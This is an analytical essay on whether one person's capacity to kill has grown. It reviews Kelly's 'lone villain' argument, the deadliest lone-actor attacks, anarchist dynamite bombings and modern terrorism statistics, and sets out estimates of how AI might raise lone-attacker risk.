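# Individual destructive capacity and society's resilience: the historical record and the effect of AI

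## What is claimed, and what would count as a test?

Individual destructive capacity is the harm that one person or a small group could cause with the means they can realistically obtain and use. Researchers in terrorism studies, arms control and, lately, artificial intelligence (AI) study it because useful inventions tend to be dangerous too. Manufacturers sold dynamite, the standard example, for civil engineering, and by 1881 Russian revolutionaries had used it to assassinate Tsar Alexander II. Automatic rifles, cars, airliners, the internet and small drones have since become available to people without an army's support, and molecular biology has made the materials for some very dangerous work easier to get. The summary of Cronin's *Power to the People* (2020), a history of how weapons and commercial technology spread to terrorists and insurgents, includes the line "Never have so many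 possessed the means to be so lethal."

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) reports that experts surveyed in 2005 for the US senator Richard Lugar gave even odds of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Nineteen hijackers killed about 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, but outside war no one acting alone has killed thousands, and no individual or small group has set off a nuclear bomb or released a plague. Either the forecasters overestimated what individuals can do, or something has limited the harm.

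### Three explanations that often run together

The no-growth claim is that a single person's capacity to kill has always been about the same. The technology writer Kevin Kelly gives the purest version in The Technium's *Myth of the Lone Villain*, proposing that an individual today cannot kill more people than one living 2,000 years ago could.

The defence claim is that individuals' destructive capacity has grown, but defences have grown with it. Maxwell Tabarrok makes a similar argument in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), that the balance between attack and defence has stayed roughly the same through several technological revolutions.

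People who make the luck-or-motive claim also accept that individual destructive capacity has grown, but they give defences little of the credit for the absence of catastrophe. They think society has been lucky, or that the people able to cause a catastrophe seldom wanted to. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, emphasises motive in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that a person with the skill to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom emphasises luck in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

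These claims are easy to confuse, but they have conflicting implications for the next invention. If the no-growth claim is right, a new tool probably changes little. If the defence claim is right, a new tool is dangerous until defences catch up, so the key measure is the adaptation lag, the time between a threat becoming available and defences against it being in place. If luck or motive kept past harm low, the historical record offers little reassurance. A tool that gives skill to people who already have the motive would then remove most of the protection. Different claims may also hold for different weapons, so rifles might fit one and viruses another.

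A general decline in violence does not settle the matter. In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (2017), the security technologist Bruce Schneier accepts the psychologist Steven Pinker's finding that violence has fallen over the long run, but points out that it concerns the average person with average technology. Schneier worries about the most extreme person with the most extreme technology. Average violence can fall while the destructive capacity of such outliers grows, and what matters is whether the second trend eventually overtakes the first. Schneier thinks the outliers' capacity is growing exponentially, but he offers no measurements, only the observation that guns, explosives and malware keep getting more harmful.

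### Terms

In a dry August, anyone with a box of matches in a village beside a pine forest has a large destructive capacity, even if they never strike one. Capacity includes only means that a person can realistically get, so understanding how a nuclear bomb works gives nobody nuclear capacity without the fissile material. Availability can matter more than invention. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, Hammes's (2020) review of Cronin's book, cites her finding that the vast majority of 1,291 reported dynamite bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory.

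Realised harm is the deaths, injuries and losses that attacks have caused. In the village, it is the houses and woodland that arsonists have burned.

Resilience is society's ability to prevent attacks, limit their damage and recover from them. A village at risk of fire, for example, can ban campfires to prevent fires, keep firebreaks between the trees to limit their spread, and buy insurance to pay for rebuilding. The chapter on resilience in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar definition, the ability to "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to" shocks, but the report's glossary leaves out resisting. The definition used here includes prevention, so the arrest of a plotter can count as evidence of resilience, which it could not if prevention were left out.

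Security institutions are the police, intelligence services, regulators, border and aviation security, and the laws they apply. In a village at risk of fire, they would include the ranger who fines people for lighting fires, but not the neighbour who keeps a hose ready or the surgeon who treats burns, though both add to resilience. So evidence that society is resilient does not by itself show that security institutions made it resilient.

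A lone actor is a person who plans and carries out an attack without direct help from others. Someone who was inspired by other people or learned methods from television still counts, unless they also had direct help, such as a friend keeping watch. Researchers who compile datasets have to decide this case by case, often with little information. *Lone-Actor terrorism in Europe*, from the Barcelona research centre CIDOB, includes an incident only if nothing indicated that a terrorist organisation had helped the attacker. It finds a slow rise in such incidents from 2009 and a sharper one from 2011. But its cases were selected from those the press covered, so some of the increase could come from journalists paying more attention.

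The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to cause a given harm, compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. If a £20 bolt cutter defeats every bicycle lock under £100, the balance favours thieves. The idea comes from strategic and military studies, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) likewise defines it by the investment each side needs to win. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that other writers use the term for the extent of the damage or the difficulty of attacking, so two people can disagree about the balance because one means spending and the other means damage. Even when the term refers to spending, no technology has one fixed balance. In computer security, a defender who spends little will miss flaws that an attacker finds, while one who spends enough can plausibly find them all first.

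### Four factors behind realised harm

It is tempting to look at the low death toll from lone attackers and conclude that defences must be strong. The inference fails because harm is a product of several things, and defences are only one influence on each of them:

*realised harm = people able × share who try × share of attempts that succeed × damage per success*

Risk modellers use similar formulas. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, combine the first two factors into the total number of attacks. In both versions, a rise in any factor can increase the harm, but the total may not show it if another factor falls.

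Suppose an island has 1,000 people able to carry out a deadly attack. Each year one in a hundred of them tries, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success kills five people, which makes five deaths a year. A new tool then lets a successful attacker kill fifty. Capacity has risen tenfold, and if nothing else changes, the island should expect fifty deaths a year. But the toll could stay at five in three different ways.

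| The island | Attempts per year | Successes per year | Deaths per success | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After: police stop more attempts | 10 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 |
| After: fewer people want to attack | 1 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 |
| After: attackers keep striking near-empty buildings | 10 | 1 | 5 (could be 50) | 5 (expect 50) |

Defences have had an effect only in the second row of the table. In the third, the islanders have lost interest in violence, perhaps for reasons unrelated to policing. In the last, the island is ten times more dangerous than its records indicate, and the records won't reflect this until someone attacks when many people are around.

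Righetti's estimate of the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic puts numbers into the same structure. He estimates that about 89,000 people could engineer a suitable virus without being caught or stopped, and that between one in 100 million and one in three million of them would try in a given year, depending on their training. An attempt would have a 20% chance of taking off, and an epidemic might kill 2.5 million people. The resulting annual probability of an epidemic is about 0.15%, with a plausible range from 0.02% to 1.4%. In his figures, the authorities stop between a third and two thirds of would-be attackers, which cuts the risk by a factor of three at most. Lack of laboratory skill cuts it by a factor of between five and a thousand, depending on training, and the rarity of anyone trying cuts it by a factor of millions. The figures therefore give little support to the view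 that arrests and interceptions explain the absence of such attacks. The inputs are judgements about something that has never happened, though, and an expert who doubts them can change them.

The three claims are hard to keep separate because defences also affect the first factor. A law that keeps explosives out of shops reduces the number of people able to use them, and so reduces destructive capacity as defined here. If individual capacity has not grown, a defence may be the reason. A fair test of the no-growth claim therefore has to be based on what people could do if the restriction were removed.

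### What would count for and against each claim

The natural way to test the no-growth claim is to compare the death tolls of the deadliest lone attacks in different centuries, especially in places with weak policing and loose laws. If the tolls are similar across centuries even there, this would support the claim considerably. A single attack that killed far more people than any earlier one would be strong evidence against it. So would a plot that police stopped after the plotter already had working means to kill thousands, because the claim is about what one person could do.

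Testing the defence claim requires data on attempts. On the island, the death toll is the same whether police improved or fewer people wanted to attack; only the number of attempts differs. Foiled plots, which other people stop, and failed attacks, which go ahead but do not work as intended, therefore matter as much as the attacks that kill. The claim would be supported if attempts held steady while successes fell, and more strongly if the fall followed a particular security measure and appeared only where that measure applied. Low harm in places with hardly any defences would count against it. As a rough example, Hammes reports that regulating dynamite reduced bombings in Europe in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, while in the United States, which did not regulate it, bombings continued until the country dealt with the social grievances behind them. Europe and America differed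 in many other ways, so this is suggestive at most.

Luck and motive would leave different evidence, so it helps to test them separately. If motive is the explanation, many people should clearly be able to attack but very few should try, even where they would probably get away with it. A series of attempts by skilled people would refute that. If luck is the explanation, the record should contain near misses, meaning attacks that did little damage because of some detail the next attacker could get right. A long series of competent attempts that all failed would be hard to attribute to luck.

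By contrast, years without the feared event do very little to test these claims when that event is rare. Righetti estimates that, without new safeguards, AI able to coach novices through both the laboratory work and the planning would raise the annual chance of a lone-attacker epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, a sevenfold increase. Yet the probability of twenty years without such an epidemic would be about 97% at the lower rate and 81% at the higher one.

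### What a break in the pattern would look like

Three changes in the data would each amount to a break, and they need not arrive together.

A higher maximum, meaning one attack by a lone actor or small group that does far more damage than any before it, is the easiest change to see, but it is also easy to read too much into. Where harm has a heavy-tailed distribution, very large events are rare but far more likely than a bell curve would suggest, so records are broken from time to time even when the underlying risk has not changed. The maximum can also rise while defences keep total harm flat. On the island with better police, the average toll stays at five deaths a year, but about once a decade somebody kills fifty people. A new record would therefore refute the no-growth claim more surely than the defence claim.

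More frequent large attacks are better evidence, provided that researchers define "large" before looking at the data. They could use the threshold in two American state laws on AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Lone attackers with ordinary weapons have already crossed the casualty threshold, so it is far too low to define the kind of catastrophe Joy had in mind. But it is useful for counting, because a threshold that nobody ever crosses gives no data to compare over time.

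Rising total harm is the broadest sign, and for common crimes it can also be used to check forecasts. Murray and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures show no effect, its makers should review the model. The three signs also correspond loosely to different kinds of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the other resources they have. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates uplift in the success rate, in the number of attacks, and in the size and value of the targets attackers can reach. Bigger targets would tend to raise the maximum first, while more attempts and more successes would raise the frequency and the total.

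All this assumes that someone can measure the total harm. The figures for killings are tolerable, but those for cybercrime are poor. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of about $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. With a range that wide, cyber harm could double and the estimates might not show it.

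## Has one person's power to kill grown?

Kevin Kelly's *Myth of the Lone Villain* argues that one person's power to kill has not grown, a claim he calls a theorem. He first published it on his blog, The Technium, in 2012 and has since revised it with AI in mind. To check his hunch, he asked weapons experts how many enemies someone could kill alone, and they answered several hundred, whatever the technology. By his account, a person can kill hundreds with fire, poison, a machine gun or a drone, or by sinking a ship, but no weapon that one person can operate kills thousands.

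Kelly gives two reasons. The first is that people are hard to kill, so killing more of them at once takes a more complex operation with more people to run it, which limits what one person can do alone. The second is that a plan meets more resistance the more people it needs, because engineers, financiers and suppliers can refuse to take part. Someone planning to kill a great many people therefore probably won't get the help he needs.

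Kelly suspects that teams face a similar limit per person. On 11 September 2001, nineteen hijackers killed about 3,000 people. He puts this at no more than 150 deaths per hijacker, though the division gives nearly 160. The figure is much lower if al-Qaeda's leaders and supporters are counted too. For Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he divides 100,000 to 400,000 deaths by the 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the bombs, and gets roughly one death per person.

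Kelly's claim began as a hunch. In an earlier version of the essay on The Technium, he admitted that he had not gone through news reports of mass murders, as proper research would require, and asked readers for counterexamples. In the revised version he cites a long online list of rampage killers and writes, incorrectly, that "none of them managed to kill more than 100 people".

### The deadliest attacks by one or two people

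The table lists some of the deadliest known attacks of each broad type, with a few older ones for comparison. The death tolls exclude the attackers.

| Year | Place | Broad type | Attackers | People killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1875 | Bremerhaven, Germany | Explosives | 1 | about 80 |
| 1927 | Bath Township, United States | Explosives | 1 | about 45 |
| 1938 | Tsuyama, Japan | Firearms | 1 | 30 |
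| 1982 | Uiryeong, South Korea | Firearms and explosives | 1 | 56–62 |
| 1990 | New York, United States | Arson | 1 | 87 |
| 1995 | Oklahoma City, United States | Explosives | 2 | 168 |
| 1999 | EgyptAir Flight 990 | Aircraft | 1 | 216 (Egypt disputes the cause) |
| 2003 | Daegu, South Korea | Arson | 1 | 192 |
| 2011 | Oslo and Utøya, Norway | Explosives and firearms | 1 | 77 |
| 2015 | Germanwings Flight 9525 | Aircraft | 1 | 149 |
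| 2016 | Nice, France | Vehicle | 1 | 86 |
| 2017 | Las Vegas, United States | Firearms | 1 | 60 |

Daegu is the clearest counterexample. One man killed 192 people in a subway fire, and fire is one of the oldest weapons. The Germanwings co-pilot killed 149. The Oklahoma City bombing also killed more than 100, but two men were responsible, so the toll was 84 each, which is within Kelly's limit per person. EgyptAir 990 would have the highest toll in the table, but its cause is disputed. American investigators concluded that the relief first officer crashed the plane, whereas the Egyptian authorities blamed a mechanical fault. The cause of the 1997 crash of SilkAir Flight 185, which had 104 people aboard, is also disputed.

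The 1998 bombing of the American embassy in Nairobi killed 213 people, and some lists attribute it to the two men who carried it out. It does not belong in the table because al-Qaeda organised it.

A few unexplained air disasters could still change the top of the table. China Eastern Flight 5735 crashed in 2022 with 132 people aboard. The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that flight data released by American investigators support earlier suspicions about the crew. But China's aviation regulator has denied that the crash was intentional, and an aviation expert told CNN that the released material does not by itself prove intent. Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in 2014 with 239 people aboard, and nobody has recovered its flight recorders. The Air India crash of June 2025 killed 260 people, and some American officials suspect a deliberate act. The inquiry was still unfinished in mid-November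 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Investigation into Air India crash that killed 260 in final stage* (2026), so it is too early to count the crash as an attack.

If investigators eventually ruled all three deliberate, the highest toll would rise to just under 260. Tolls have exceeded Kelly's limit of 100 either way, but his order of magnitude still holds. No individual or pair acting without an organisation has killed, or come close to killing, a thousand people.

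### How much growth could the record hide?

Kelly's figure of one hundred is only an order of magnitude, which on a logarithmic scale covers everything from about 32 to 316. The record could therefore grow almost tenfold without changing his figure. It is more useful to compare the old maximum with the new one.

In 1875, an insurance fraudster killed about 80 people in Bremerhaven when explosives he meant to use to sink a passenger ship went off early, on the quay. The Daegu attack in 2003 killed 2.4 times as many. The true gap between older and more recent attacks may be smaller, because investigators in earlier centuries had little chance of identifying an arsonist after a fire that killed hundreds, so some old attacks are probably recorded as accidents.

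Population growth alone would also have raised the record. The world has about six times as many people as in 1875, so there are more potential attackers and more chances for an extreme case. As a rough calculation, if doubling the death toll makes an attack four times rarer, six times as many attackers would raise the expected record by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of six. The exact match with Daegu is a coincidence, and a different assumption would give a different factor, but a rise of this size does not require any growth in what one person can do.

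American shootings seem at first to be stronger evidence against Kelly. The record death toll for a shooting by one person was about 15 in 1966, then rose to 22 in 1984, 23 in 1991, 32 in 2007, 49 in 2016 and 60 in 2017. It grew fourfold in 51 years, while the country's population grew by only about two thirds. Shootings that killed 20 or more people also became more common, with two between 1966 and 2006 and seven since.

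But the rise looks much smaller when other countries are included. A South Korean police officer killed between 56 and 62 people in 1982, mostly with firearms, and the Las Vegas gunman roughly matched that record 35 years later. Kelly's theorem also concerns the most people one person can kill by any means, not just with guns. Bombers and arsonists had already reached the death tolls of the deadliest American gunmen, and their highest tolls are still greater.

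Deliberate air crashes are the best candidate for a new kind of destructive capacity, since they were impossible before there were airliners. Bloomberg News found that murder-suicide by pilots was the second most common cause of death in crashes of Western-built airliners between 2011 and 2020. Deaths from these crashes increased between 1991 and 2020, while accidental deaths fell considerably. Engineers and regulators made flying much safer against faults and errors, but those improvements did less to protect passengers from a pilot who wanted to crash.

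### The typical attack is far from the maximum

Most mass shootings kill very few people, and estimates of their frequency vary widely with the definition. *A Statistical Analysis of the Impact of Gun Ownership on Mass Shootings* uses a broad definition and counts 4,216 in the United States, excluding Washington, DC, between 2013 and 2022. These shootings killed 4,473 people and injured 17,497, an average of about one death and four injuries per shooting.

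Narrower definitions give fewer but deadlier cases. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Mass Shooting Factsheet* (2018) covers targeted attacks in public or populated places. As of October 2026, it listed 518 shootings and 1,745 deaths since 1966, or 3.4 deaths per shooting. A project led by the criminologist James Densley includes only shootings in which at least four people were killed in public, and has catalogued about 200 American mass shooters over six decades. The broad definition yields twenty times as many cases in ten years as the strictest does in sixty.

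The nine shootings that killed 20 or more people make up under 2% of the incidents in the Rockefeller Institute's data but about a sixth of the deaths. The average death toll therefore doesn't describe either an ordinary shooting or the rare kind that people fear most.

The annual number of mass shootings rose and then fell. *A Statistical Analysis* counts 248 in 2013 and 631 in 2022, with the sharpest increase from 410 in 2019 to 602 in 2020. *Mass Shootings in the US Fast Facts* (Boschma, Merrill and Murphy-Teixidor, 2026) reports figures from the Gun Violence Archive, which counts incidents where at least four people are shot, whether or not anyone dies. The archive's total peaked at 690 in 2021 and fell to 407 in 2025, the lowest since before the pandemic.

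Deaths followed a similar course. Axios' *Mass killings in U.S. fall to nearly two-decade low* (2025) draws on a database that the Associated Press and USA Today maintain with Northeastern University. The database counts incidents in which someone intentionally kills four or more people, by any means, within 24 hours, not counting the killer. It recorded 46 in 2019 and 17 by early December 2025, the lowest count since the series began in 2006. Such small totals swing a lot from year to year, and experts in MPR News' *Mass killings in 2025 in the U.S. hit the lowest level* (2025) warn that the fall may only be a return to the average. James Alan Fox, the criminologist who manages the database, complains in Northeastern University's *Mass killings hit a 20-year low in US, Northeastern data shows* (2025) that the public's sense of how common mass shootings are does not match the data.

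The long-run trend is harder to judge. *Characterization of Mass Shootings by State, 2014-2022* (Barnard, Wright-Kelly and colleagues, 2023) reports that American mass shootings have become more frequent, and that more than half have happened since 2000. That share is weaker evidence of an increase than it sounds. If the count starts in 1966, as the Rockefeller Institute's does, about 40% of the years up to 2022 are since 2000, and the country had more people in those years, so a constant rate per person would already put close to half of the shootings in that period.

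Barnard and colleagues put the number of mass shootings in the United States at more than ten times that of other developed countries. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Introducing the Global Mass Shooting Factsheet* (June 2026) agrees that the United States is far ahead but finds that mass shootings increasingly affect other countries too. The CIDOB data described earlier also point to a rise in lone-actor terrorism in Europe, though in the number of incidents rather than in deaths per incident.

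More frequent attacks could come entirely from a rise in the share of people who try, which is one term in the formula for realised harm, so they are not evidence that each attacker has become more capable. The growing number of very deadly American shootings since 2007 is better evidence about capacity. The typical shooting, which kills one to three people, is almost no guide to how many people a determined attacker could kill.

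### What deaths per attacker leaves out

Kelly's ratio depends on whom he counts as an attacker, and he counts inconsistently. He includes everyone who worked on the Manhattan Project for the atomic bombs, but for 11 September he includes only the nineteen hijackers and not the tens of thousands of people who designed and built the airliners. Counting only the roughly 25 men aboard the two planes that dropped the atomic bombs would give, by his own figures, between 4,000 and 16,000 deaths per attacker. Counting the aircraft workers would bring the ratio for 11 September below one.

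For lone attackers, the more relevant count is the one that leaves out the builders, because it indicates what a few people can do once the means of killing exist. Including the builders is useful for estimating how much labour went into those means. Without them, the ratio of deaths to attackers for nuclear weapons is far above the hundreds. The air crews were not lone actors, since they were fighting a war with a state behind them, but their example refutes the idea that human beings are too hard to kill for a handful of people to kill thousands.

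It also exposes a gap in the argument about cooperation. Kelly assumes that a villain has to recruit helpers, who can refuse. But a pilot who crashes an airliner uses the work of thousands of people who thought they were building transport and had no reason to resist. Kelly does discuss the hijackers of 2001, who turned an existing technology into a weapon. He answers that society works hard to make its technologies difficult to misuse on a large scale, for instance by keeping explosives away from homes. That may well be true, but it is a version of the defence claim.

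Helpers complicate the count of deaths per attacker, even in attacks that look solitary. At Oklahoma City one man carried out the bombing, a second helped him prepare, and a third knew of the plan and warned nobody. Depending on how many of the three are counted, the ratio is 168, 84 or 56 deaths per person. For 11 September, if a hypothetical 100 more people had helped with money, training or planning, the ratio would fall from nearly 160 to about 25. The choice of whom to count can alone put an attack above or below Kelly's old limit of 100.

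Crowding and medical care distort the comparison in opposite directions. The Tsuyama gunman of 1938 attacked a village at night, killing 30 people and injuring 3. The Las Vegas gunman of 2017 attacked a concert crowd, killing 60 and wounding at least 413. The later attack killed twice as many people but hit about fourteen times as many. The size of the crowd and the weapons each explain some of this difference. Doctors also saved many people in 2017 who would probably have died of the same wounds in 1938, so comparing deaths alone understates how much more damage a gunman can now do.

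A death toll also depends on the condition of the place and how the people in charge respond. After the Daegu fire, South Korean courts jailed the arsonist and also jailed train staff for negligence. The same act on a better-run railway would have killed fewer people, so the 192 deaths can't all be attributed to one man's power. Modern infrastructure can concentrate hundreds of people in one place and make them depend on a few operators, but it can also protect them with fire exits, sprinklers and trained staff. Whether the danger or the protection is greater varies by system.

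### Could people do more than they have done?

People who think individual capacity has grown can object that the table shows only what attackers did, not what they could have done. The people with the most dangerous skills may never have tried. This objection is reasonable, but it must be limited to what people could realistically get and use, because otherwise no record could count against it.

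Aircraft provide a limited test of whether the highest toll in the table understates what one person could do, because we know that pilots have the means to kill everyone aboard. The largest airliners carry more than 500 people, over twice that toll, so it does understate what some individuals could do. But the officers of nineteenth-century emigrant ships could also have killed hundreds of people. The number of people in such positions has grown a great deal, far more than the number each could kill, so Kelly is roughly right on this point.

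The objection is strongest for biology. Kelly does not believe that a rogue scientist could make a deadly virus alone, because the scientist would have to keep testing it without help and without dying of it. Righetti's estimate, by contrast, assumes that tens of thousands of people could make one, and that the epidemic might kill millions. If even a hundredth of those people could do it, one person could already kill thousands of times as many people as any attack in the table did, and the table does not reflect this for lack of attempts. If Kelly is right about the testing, the number of people who could do it is close to zero. A list of fires, shootings and plane crashes cannot settle which of them is right, because none of those attackers faced the same technical problem.

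Kelly's theorem holds up fairly well for fire, explosives, guns and vehicles, where the maximum death toll has perhaps doubled or tripled since 1875. There is much less reason to think it holds for weapons that spread by themselves. Kelly accepts that society could invent something that would let one person kill thousands. He expects social pressure on the funders and engineers to prevent it, so the limit depends on how many people such a project needs. In the revised essay, he grants that AI might one day replace those people, but he expects society to use the same AI to stop the abuse.

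## What do the records of terrorism and war show?

The deadliest attacks by one or two people indicate how much harm an individual has managed to do. We need total deaths to tell whether societies lost more lives overall as the means of doing harm spread. Dynamite is the earliest good test. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867, and by the 1880s members of one movement wanted to use it on people.

### Dynamite and the anarchists

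Anarchists called their attacks "propaganda by the deed". *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* (Jensen, 2009) records bombings and assassinations in sixteen countries between 1880 and 1914. Jensen compares the period's writing about dynamite with Robert Oppenheimer's apocalyptic language about the first atomic bomb. Newspapers presented unconnected attacks as one worldwide conspiracy, although nearly all the attackers acted alone or in small groups. In 1898 the German Kaiser stayed away from Egypt because he feared the Italian anarchists living there.

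The fear had some basis. Anarchists or former anarchists killed seven monarchs, presidents and prime ministers between 1894 and 1912, more than any other terrorist group in history. But Jensen notes that daggers and pistols were often more practical and more lethal than dynamite.

Anarchist attacks killed few people outside Russia. Jensen first estimated that they killed at least 160 people and injured about 500 there from 1880 to 1914. His *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914* (2015) raises the estimate to more than 220 killed and over 750 injured, but it covers a slightly longer period and includes attacks that were only alleged to be anarchist. The higher death toll averages about six a year over 37 years, and the total is not much more than the number of people the arsonist in Daegu killed in one morning.

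According to Jensen, anarchist terrorism did not exist in Russia until the revolution of 1905, when central authority collapsed for a time. Terrorists of all kinds murdered about 4,000 people there in 1906 and 1907, and Jensen cites an estimate by the historian Anna Geifman that anarchists were responsible for at least half. He is more cautious in his 2015 article, where he writes that the worldwide anarchist toll, including Russia, "may be over 1,000". Even on that figure, Russian anarchists killed more than three times as many people in about a decade as anarchists everywhere else had killed since 1878, though their dynamite was no better than that of the French or the Spanish.

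Explosives laws may partly explain why some countries suffered more attacks than others. Britain passed one in 1883 and largely escaped the attacks of the 1890s, while France, Spain and Italy passed theirs while those attacks were under way. This is consistent with Hammes's report that regulating dynamite reduced bombings in Europe. However, Belgium passed a law in 1886 and still suffered bombings, and Jensen attributes Britain's escape more to its stable institutions and very large trade unions than to its laws.

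He explains the end of the wave in much the same way. In the 1890s the Italian government repressed anarchists harshly, which created martyrs and a desire for revenge, and in 1900 an anarchist killed King Umberto. Giovanni Giolitti, the dominant politician of the following years, allowed unions and strikes, refused to pass special laws against anarchists, and encouraged the public to see bomb-throwers as delinquents rather than rebels. Anarchist terrorism almost disappeared from Italian politics. Spain kept repressing and torturing anarchists, and the attacks there continued.

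Police work helped too. Informers probably saved the Italian king from several attempts, and Britain's Special Branch prevented some bombings. But Jensen doubts that police measures alone were the main reason for the decline, and Kassel concludes in *Terrorism and the International Anarchist Movement* that law enforcement could not significantly limit the attacks. The comparison covers only a handful of countries, which differed in wealth, politics and policing all at once, so it can't separate these causes with any confidence. But the attacks did decline while dynamite remained in wide use.

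Anarchists carried out their deadliest single attack in 1920, after the wave had passed, when a bomb on Wall Street killed 33 people by Jensen's count. The worst violence of those years was in Barcelona, where rival gangs working for employers and for the unions murdered over 700 people between 1919 and 1923 in something close to a civil war. Leaving out Russia's civil war and Spain's worst years, Jensen finds at least 93 deaths from anarchist attacks worldwide after 1914.

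### Two modern counts that do not fit together

The longest modern series is the Global Terrorism Database, which the research consortium START maintains at the University of Maryland. It begins in 1970 and contains more than 200,000 incidents. According to START's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the project lost its funding after collecting part of the data for 2021, so the dataset ends in 2020. The data for 1993 are missing because someone lost the index cards before they reached the university.

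The method also changed. Researchers recorded attacks as they happened, except for those from 1998 to 2007, which they reconstructed later. In 2012 START improved its methods and found more incidents. It warns that jumps in the data around 1998, 2008 and 2012 may partly result from these changes. Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database* also warns about the data for the early decades outside Western Europe and North America, because researchers worked mainly from news reports and some countries had few reporters.

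Two of START's rules matter for the argument about resilience. First, its death tolls include the attackers. START counted more than 34,000 deaths for 2016, and over 11,600 of them, about a third, were attackers. Second, its database includes failed attacks but leaves out plots that the authorities stopped before anyone attempted an attack, so it misses many of the plots that a test of the defence claim has to count.

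The Global Terrorism Index, which the Institute for Economics and Peace publishes each year, is more up to date. The think tank once relied on START's data but now uses TerrorismTracker, a commercial database that begins in January 2007. *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) reports that deaths from terrorism peaked at 10,882 in 2015 and fell to a low of 5,582 in 2025.

The two series differ too much to be joined into one line from 1970 to the present. The Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2016* (2016), which used START's data, gave 29,376 deaths for 2015, 2.7 times the institute's current figure for that year. Comparing the old figure for 2015 with the new one for 2025 would show an 81% fall in deaths, whereas the new series alone shows a 49% fall.

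START's figures vary as well. It reported that deaths in 2016 were 10% lower than in 2015, which implies roughly 38,000 deaths in 2015 rather than 29,376. Terrorism overlaps with insurgency, and researchers who separate the two differently, or count dead attackers differently, can reach very different totals without making a mistake. The direction of change within one series is therefore more reliable than the totals.

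### What is behind the recent fall?

The yearly total depends heavily on a few large attacks. The table uses figures from the 2026 Index, and its last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Year | Deaths from terrorism | Deadliest attack | All other deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8,654 | 1,150 | 7,504 |
| 2024 | 7,714 | 237 | 7,477 |
| 2025 | 5,582 | 120 | 5,462 |

The deadliest attack of 2023 was the Hamas assault on Israel on 7 October, which accounts for nearly all of the apparent fall in terrorism deaths between 2023 and 2024. Without the largest attack in each year, the two death tolls are almost identical. The fall in 2025 was broader, with only one attack killing more than 100 people, compared with five in 2024.

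Even so, better defences may not explain the worldwide fall in deaths in 2025, because deaths can also fall when attackers are winning. Burkina Faso accounts for almost a third of the fall, with 686 fewer deaths. Civilian deaths there dropped from 996 to 157, while deaths of soldiers and police rose from 419 to 643. The Institute for Economics and Peace thinks jihadists in the region are attacking civilians less because they want the support of people in territory they have recently taken. The jihadists have also turned to blockading cities.

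### Nearly all the deaths are in conflict zones

The Index records 158,987 deaths from 2007 to 2025, and 98% of them were in countries involved in a conflict at the time. All twenty of the deadliest attacks of 2025 were in seven African countries with active jihadist groups. Many were assaults on army bases by large armed units, including the deadliest attack, which killed 120 soldiers in Burkina Faso. Such attacks show how strong an insurgency is, but very little about what one person could do.

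Deaths from terrorism in the West rose by 280% in 2025, from 15 to 57. Attackers killed 29 of the 57 in two incidents, a truck attack in New Orleans and a shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Without those incidents, deaths still nearly doubled, to 28. But both deaths and attacks have fallen over the longer term. Terrorists killed 194 people in the West in 2016, and the number of attacks fell from 176 in 2017 to 53 in 2025.

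Lone actors carried out 93% of the fatal attacks in the West over the past five years, though this is not their share of deaths. The Bondi Beach attack is not counted among the 93% because a father and son carried it out together. The share of Western attacks that the Institute could link to a specific group fell from 44% in 2007 to under 20% in 2025.

The world total is therefore a very poor way to detect growth in individual destructive capacity. If terrorists in the West had killed ten times as many people in 2025, the worldwide toll would have been about 9% higher, a small change for a series that fell by 28% in a single year. Detecting an effect of new technology on lone attackers requires examining the Western figures separately, but they are so small that two attacks can double them.

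The Index records 990 deaths from terrorism in the West between 2007 and 2025, or about 52 a year. Anarchists outside Russia killed about six people a year before 1914. The West's population has more than doubled since then, so the ninefold difference is perhaps fourfold per head. The real increase is probably smaller, because Jensen counted only anarchist attacks and left out Irish and other nationalist bombers, whereas the Index covers every ideology. That increase is modest considering how much easier it has become to get cars, fast-firing guns and technical information.

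### Do deaths follow technology or the weakness of states?

Deaths from terrorism have fallen in some places and risen in others as new technology has spread. If the technology were the main cause, they should have risen more or less everywhere. Since 2007, smartphones, encrypted messaging and cheap drones have reached almost every country, while deaths from terrorism have fallen by 99% in Iraq and by 95% in Afghanistan. In the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara, they rose from 144 in 2010 to 4,043 in 2023. The region's share of the world's terrorism deaths rose from under 1% in 2007 to more than half in 2025.

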